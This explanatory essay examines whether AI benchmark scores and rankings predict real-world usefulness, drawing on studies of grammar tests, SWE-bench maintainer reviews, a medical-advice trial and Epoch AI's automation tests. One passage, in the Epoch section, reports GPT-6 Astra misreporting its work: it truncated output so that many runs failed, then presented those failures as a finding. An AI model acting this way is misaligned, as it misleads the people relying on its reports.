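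When a language model's score understates its ability, the cause is often the way the evaluator asks. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. To measure knowledge of grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They also showed the model both sentences and asked which was more grammatical. The second method also requires the model to interpret the question and answer with a number. Models generally did better with the first method, and the difference tended to be larger for smaller models.

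Hu and Frank found a similar pattern when they compared choosing an answer with writing one. This comparison is weaker evidence of hidden ability, because a model without the ability can still guess correctly from a list. In one item, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more, so the coat costs $1.50, although $3 is the tempting answer. On such items, small models were slightly more likely to give the right answer than the tempting one, but much more likely to give some other answer than either. Offering only two options therefore overstated their ability to reason. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with either method. On that test, the gap between the methods was smaller for larger models overall, but it stayed roughly flat in Pythia and OLMo, two of the four model families tested in more than one size. Both families barely beat chance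 when asked directly.

These models are all old, and current ones have little trouble understanding a plain question, but the same dispute now arises over harder tasks. In 2025, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models failed on long logic puzzles. Critics quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* replied that people also fail such puzzles without pen and paper. They argued that, without a human baseline under the same restrictions, the failure didn't show that the models couldn't reason.

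### The case against using human tests unchanged

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 conference talk, that researchers should study models as psychologists study babies and animals. An exam such as the SAT may be valid for people because it relies on assumptions about how people answer. Models can memorise far more and exploit patterns in the questions that people would miss, so a model's good score may not mean what a person's would.

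Mitchell's main historical example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with its hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry concluded that the ability was genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. It had been reading people's faces to tell when to stop. More sums, or harder ones, would not have revealed this as long as the questioner knew the answers.

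Similar controls are possible for models. Mitchell and a colleague took analogy problems such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" and rewrote them to use an alphabet with some letters reordered, which they included in the problem. People did about as well on the altered problems as on the originals, but GPT models did substantially worse.

Mitchell's group also gave o3 and two other models simple visual puzzles as grids of numbers and asked them to explain the rules. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In some of the other cases, they relied on the numbers that stood for colours, which were meant to be arbitrary. The models may not have used the rules they stated, although those rules nearly always matched their grids. When given the same puzzles as pictures, the models sometimes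 stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid, often because they misjudged its size. Accuracy overstated the models' reasoning on the numerical version and understated it on the visual one.

Ying and colleagues make a related objection to tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. Many AI benchmarks copy the Sally-Anne test, in which a child predicts where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away. Psychologists have used at least 220 tasks and measures for theory of mind, and the Sally-Anne test covers only false beliefs. Developers can also train a model to do well on it, while children normally take it without practice.

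### The case for judging a model by its results

For many purposes, it doesn't matter how a model gets its answers. A calculator is useful whether or not it understands division, and a proof is correct if every step is valid, no matter who or what wrote it. Ying and colleagues accept that weather forecasting and protein structure prediction don't need humanlike systems. They also discuss the view that even a common-sense system only has to work and be understandable. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) goes further and argues that imitating the steps of human reasoning is a form of reasoning if it solves problems or produces new information. The paper points out that people also rely on habit and rules of thumb for much of their thinking.

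This is a strong defence of scores as evidence about the tasks tested. Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions from the same source, whether or not it has potemkins.

The defence is weaker when someone uses the score to predict success at a different task, because the prediction then depends on what produced the score. The horse Clever Hans answered correctly when his questioner knew the answer, but his record was useless to anyone who needed him to work out a sum they couldn't do themselves. A hospital that trusts a model with patients because it passed a medical licensing exam takes the same kind of risk, since talking to a confused patient is a different task from answering exam questions. The hospital can reduce that risk by testing the model on the work itself, without first deciding whether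 the model thinks like a doctor.

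## Do scores and rankings hold outside the benchmark?

An exam can be a poor guide to a job because its scores don't predict who will do the job well, or because taking the exam is very unlike doing the job. Testing specialists treat these problems separately. Predictive validity is how well scores predict a result people care about, such as a trainee's later job performance. Researchers measure it by comparing the scores with the results. Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks and conditions resemble the setting where people will use the ability.

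How closely a test resembles real use doesn't determine how well it predicts results there. A vocabulary quiz looks nothing like a law degree, but it may predict law students' grades fairly well. A driving test on public roads closely resembles ordinary driving, but if nearly everyone passes, an insurer can learn very little from the result about who will crash. So a designer who makes a benchmark more realistic still has to check its scores against results in use.

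Most AI benchmarks use narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a maths problem. This partly matches how people use AI at work, which is still mostly for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. But a person then has to judge, correct and combine the model's output, and a benchmark that grades only the model omits that work.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

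SWE-bench Verified should have fairly good ecological validity because its problems come from real software projects, although Epoch AI notes that they are mainly simple bugs from a few well-known projects. In those projects, a programmer submits a fix as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and either merge the code or ask for changes. The benchmark replaces this review with automatic tests.

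METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes an experiment that added review by project maintainers, which the benchmark leaves out. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their past decisions, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68.

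With that adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for such fixes could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points.

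Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Other fixes broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The experiment shows that a score of 60% didn't mean a maintainer could merge 60% of what the model submitted. It doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR notes that they had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints about quality.

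The size of the gap may differ for other models or larger jobs. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in an earlier METR study. In that study, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks.

A large lead on the benchmark corresponded to work that maintainers judged better, but small leads were unreliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 30 fixes that passed the tests and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 51, and maintainers accepted far more of the newer model's work. Claude Opus 4 produced 60 passing fixes, but maintainers would merge only slightly more of them than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-5 produced 61, but its code was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

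METR also connects the gap with its surprising finding from early 2025 that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. If much of the code that passes tests still needs repair, the repair time might explain part of the slowdown, though there are other possible causes.

### Medical advice with a patient in the conversation

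A model can fail to help the public even when it can answer correctly, because users must give it the relevant facts and recognise good advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters in a trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each situation should consider. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

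The table gives the share of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions a condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant includes one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

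The models performed worse partly because they received incomplete information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something important. Results got worse still because participants didn't pick out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The participants' final lists were barely better, with 38.7% of the conditions correct.

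People who used their own methods were more likely to name a relevant condition than people who used chatbots. Their odds were 1.76 times as high, roughly the difference between 46% and 33%. The two groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek help. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time.

For each scenario, the researchers selected questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on those questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

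The researchers also tried a test in which another language model played the patient, which resembles a consultation much more closely than a multiple-choice question does. This test also predicted real people's results poorly. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and the scenarios that were easy for them were not the ones that were easy for people. For choosing where to seek help, a 10-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only 2 to 3 points among real people. For naming conditions, simulated and real results were unrelated across scenarios.

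All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Bean, Payne and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using these models will benefit. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or panic. The trial tested only three models, which is too few to show whether MedQA ranks models correctly for this use.

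### A research organisation tries to automate its own work

Epoch AI, which compiles the capabilities index described earlier, has tested whether the index's top models can do its employees' jobs. Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model received roughly the background a new employee would get, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

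Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements in the grading rubrics, which described what Epoch AI would expect of an employee. The work on every task would still have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited output length so severely that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

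A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still often fail to complete the task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only about 60% of the time. At 65% each, it would do so about 1% of the time. Real mistakes tend to cluster in the same attempts, so the true rates would be higher. Even so, a benchmark that gives credit for each part can look nearly solved while few of the results are usable. Once a model is close to meeting all the requirements, modest gains on each could quickly make it useful.

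Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. The model's success on the task carried over to real use, probably because the task was itself part of that work.

In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the capabilities index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard for an employee, not even the two that led the index.

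These are a few tasks at one small organisation, and other employers may have easier work or lower standards. The October results broadly agree with the index. The leading closed models did best, particularly at well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those. But no one could tell from the index what score a model needs to be good enough to replace an employee.

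Epoch AI's researchers take a similar view of benchmarks that use economically valuable tasks. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of their February 2026 report, they expect AI to become more useful as it improves on these benchmarks, but consider the tasks too self-contained to show that AI can automate whole jobs.

### Matching a model's abilities to a task

Few organisations can afford to run trials like these for every model and every job. An alternative is to compare what a job requires with what a model can do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues developed a way to do this with existing benchmark results.

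They wrote rubrics for rating how much of each ability an item demands. Some rubrics cover basic mental abilities, such as attention and verbal comprehension, and others cover fields of knowledge. The rest cover things that make an item harder but aren't tied to a particular ability: how much material there is to process, how unusual the item is, and how hard it is to guess. These last rubrics help account for contamination and lucky guesses.

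GPT-4o applied the rubrics to the items. The researchers then plotted each model's success rate against the demand level for each ability. A model's ability score is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model that gets nearly all items right when they demand level 2 reasoning, half at level 4, and almost none at level 5 has a reasoning score of about 4. A model's scores across all the abilities form its profile.

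Evaluators can then compare the profile with the demands of a task that appears in no benchmark. For example, reviewing a company's contracts might demand level 3 reasoning, level 3 knowledge of law and level 5 ability to handle long text. A model with abilities of 5, 4 and 3 in these areas would probably fail because the documents are too long, even though its average ability exceeds the average demand. A model with abilities of 4, 4 and 5 would be a better choice, but a single score from a benchmark of short questions could easily rank the first model higher.

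Unlike factor analysis, this method can profile a single model from its results alone, and the rubrics define each ability from the start.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from an item's demand ratings whether a given model would get the item right. This differs from the contracts example, which compared a model's profile with the demands directly. In a 2025 preprint, they reported that the assessor's predictions were better than those of programs that used the text of the items, especially for tasks or benchmarks that were not in its training data.

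This is promising because ordinary benchmark scores help least with new tasks. But an assessor can predict better than the alternatives and still be wrong too often for a hospital or a bank. They would also need it to be well calibrated, meaning that a model succeeds on about 80 of every 100 tasks for which the assessor gives it an 80% chance. The unfamiliar tasks in these tests were also benchmark items with known answers, so accurate predictions on them aren't direct evidence that an assessor can predict how a model will perform with real users.

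The method can only account for demands that someone has put into a rubric. In the Oxford trial, the models needed to draw out symptoms that people forgot to mention and then explain which of several possibilities mattered most. Rating the written scenarios would not have captured either demand, because both arose from the conversation. A trial with real users is a good way to notice such demands so that they can be added to the rubric.

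Skill can also carry over to a new task while the score changes. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which models played the card-based video game *Slay the Spire* and its 2026 sequel, which the models knew much less about. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. It had therefore learned more than facts about the original game. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so nobody could have predicted the sequel win rate from the original win rate alone.

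### The defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, has written a new book on benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." If benchmarks are so flawed, it is hard to see how researchers who relied on them for decades made so much progress.

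Progress mostly requires accurate rankings. A researcher choosing between two training methods needs to know which is better, and it doesn't matter whether the better one would score 76% or 64% on a different set of questions. If models keep the same order from one test to another, researchers will keep the right methods even when every score is misleading.

The best-known evidence comes from ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. By 2019, researchers had been tuning their models to the same test images for most of a decade, and many people suspected that the apparent progress was partly an illusion. That year, Benjamin Recht and colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, for which they collected new test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

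Accuracy on the new images fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models stayed almost the same, and models with higher scores on the old images had even larger leads on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder and that years of reusing the old test had not caused the drop. ImageNet scores were therefore far too high as predictions of accuracy on new photographs, but they could usually be used to choose the better of two models.

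The experiment is strong evidence that years of competition on one test need not ruin its rankings. It is weaker evidence that rankings hold in practical use, because the new images came from the same kind of source and had the same 1,000 categories. It also dates from a time when researchers generally trained image classifiers on the same supplied images, so the models were trained for the test in much the same way.

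### Different preparation, different rankings

Some developers train language models on material that resembles a test, so models differ greatly in how prepared they are for it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They argue that it may explain why one family of models looks better than another, though they don't consider it malpractice, since a developer can reasonably teach a model the kind of task it will face.

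Their remedy is to give every model the same additional training on relevant material just before the test. Similarly, if one of two students has worked through years of past papers and both then spend a month on the same papers, the difference in their exam results will depend less on who had practised before. The additional training also removed most cases of "emergence", in which an ability seems to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size.

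Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model on a benchmark's training questions, tested it on the separate test questions, and compared the rankings across benchmarks. Before the extra training, even benchmarks meant to test similar skills often ranked the models differently.

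The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation calculated from every possible pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Giving models the same training before testing them made benchmarks rank them more similarly, according to a summary of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The average rank correlation between benchmarks (Kendall's tau) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two typical benchmarks would have disagreed about the order of roughly 440 of the 1,830 pairs among the 61 models before the training, and roughly 220 after it. Unequal preparation can therefore account for about half of the disagreement.

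Training every model on every benchmark is expensive, and many benchmarks have no training questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to prepare models with reinforcement learning at test time, without separate training data. This method brought the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another set of maths problems, much closer together. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it already agreed, and the method correctly left them unchanged.

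This is good evidence that much of the disagreement between language-model benchmarks comes from differences in preparation, and that rankings are more stable once those differences are removed. But a ranking made after equal training measures how good each model could become at a task with practice, which Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt call its potential. This suits a company that plans to train a model on its own data. For someone who will use the model as released, preparation matters too, because the model that has practised more may really be better at the task today. The researchers acknowledge this and say direct evaluation remains useful for judging whether a model is ready to deploy.

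Even if all 24 tests ranked the models in the same order, maintainers or patients could still prefer a different order for reasons that no benchmark covers, such as GPT-5's weaker code quality.

The defence also weakens the claim that each benchmark measures the ability in its name. In a 2025 version of the paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt reported that equal training reduced the table of scores "to essentially rank one", meaning that each score is roughly one number for the model multiplied by one number for the benchmark. This fits the earlier finding that reasoning and knowledge tests rank models in much the same way. A stable ranking on a reasoning test is therefore no evidence about reasoning in particular.

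### Better than the others, or good enough?

A stable ranking is enough for some decisions, such as comparing training methods or choosing a supplier after deciding to use AI for a job. But the ranking has to be for the right kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software index. A software company that relied on the overall ranking would have chosen the model with the weaker software results.

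A buyer must also decide whether to use any model at all, which is harder. A ranking isn't enough to decide this, because the order can be the same whether all the models are good enough or none of them are. Suppose three models succeed at 90%, 80% and 70% of a benchmark's tasks, but at only 45%, 40% and 35% of the corresponding tasks at work. The ranking is the same in both settings, but if the job requires 95%, even the top model isn't good enough.

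The results above include real cases of this kind. In the Oxford trial, people were better off with their usual sources than with the three chatbots, so even a perfect ranking would only have identified the best of the three. The top two models on Epoch AI's index both fell short of its standard for employees.

A ranking is more informative when combined with one result from the job itself. If a company's current model handles customer questions well, and the rankings carry over to that work, a higher-ranked model should be good enough too. If the top-ranked model fails, there is little point in trying lower-ranked ones. Both inferences are safest when the gap in the ranking is large, because METR's maintainers saw little benefit from some of the smaller gains on SWE-bench Verified. They also depend on people using the model in the same way. A higher-ranked model that writes longer replies,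 for instance, could leave users more confused.

Someone has to get that first result by trying a model on the work, and a short trial can rule out only fairly high failure rates. A model that fails 10% of the time has a 4% chance of completing 30 independent tasks without a mistake (0.9<sup>30</sup>), so if a model completes all 30, the company can be reasonably confident that its failure rate is below about 10%. To be as confident that the rate is below 1%, the company would need to see about 300 tasks without a failure. Thirty tasks may be plenty for drafting charts that an employee will check anyway, but even 300 would leave open a failure rate of nearly 1%, which could be too high for advice on whether to call an ambulance.
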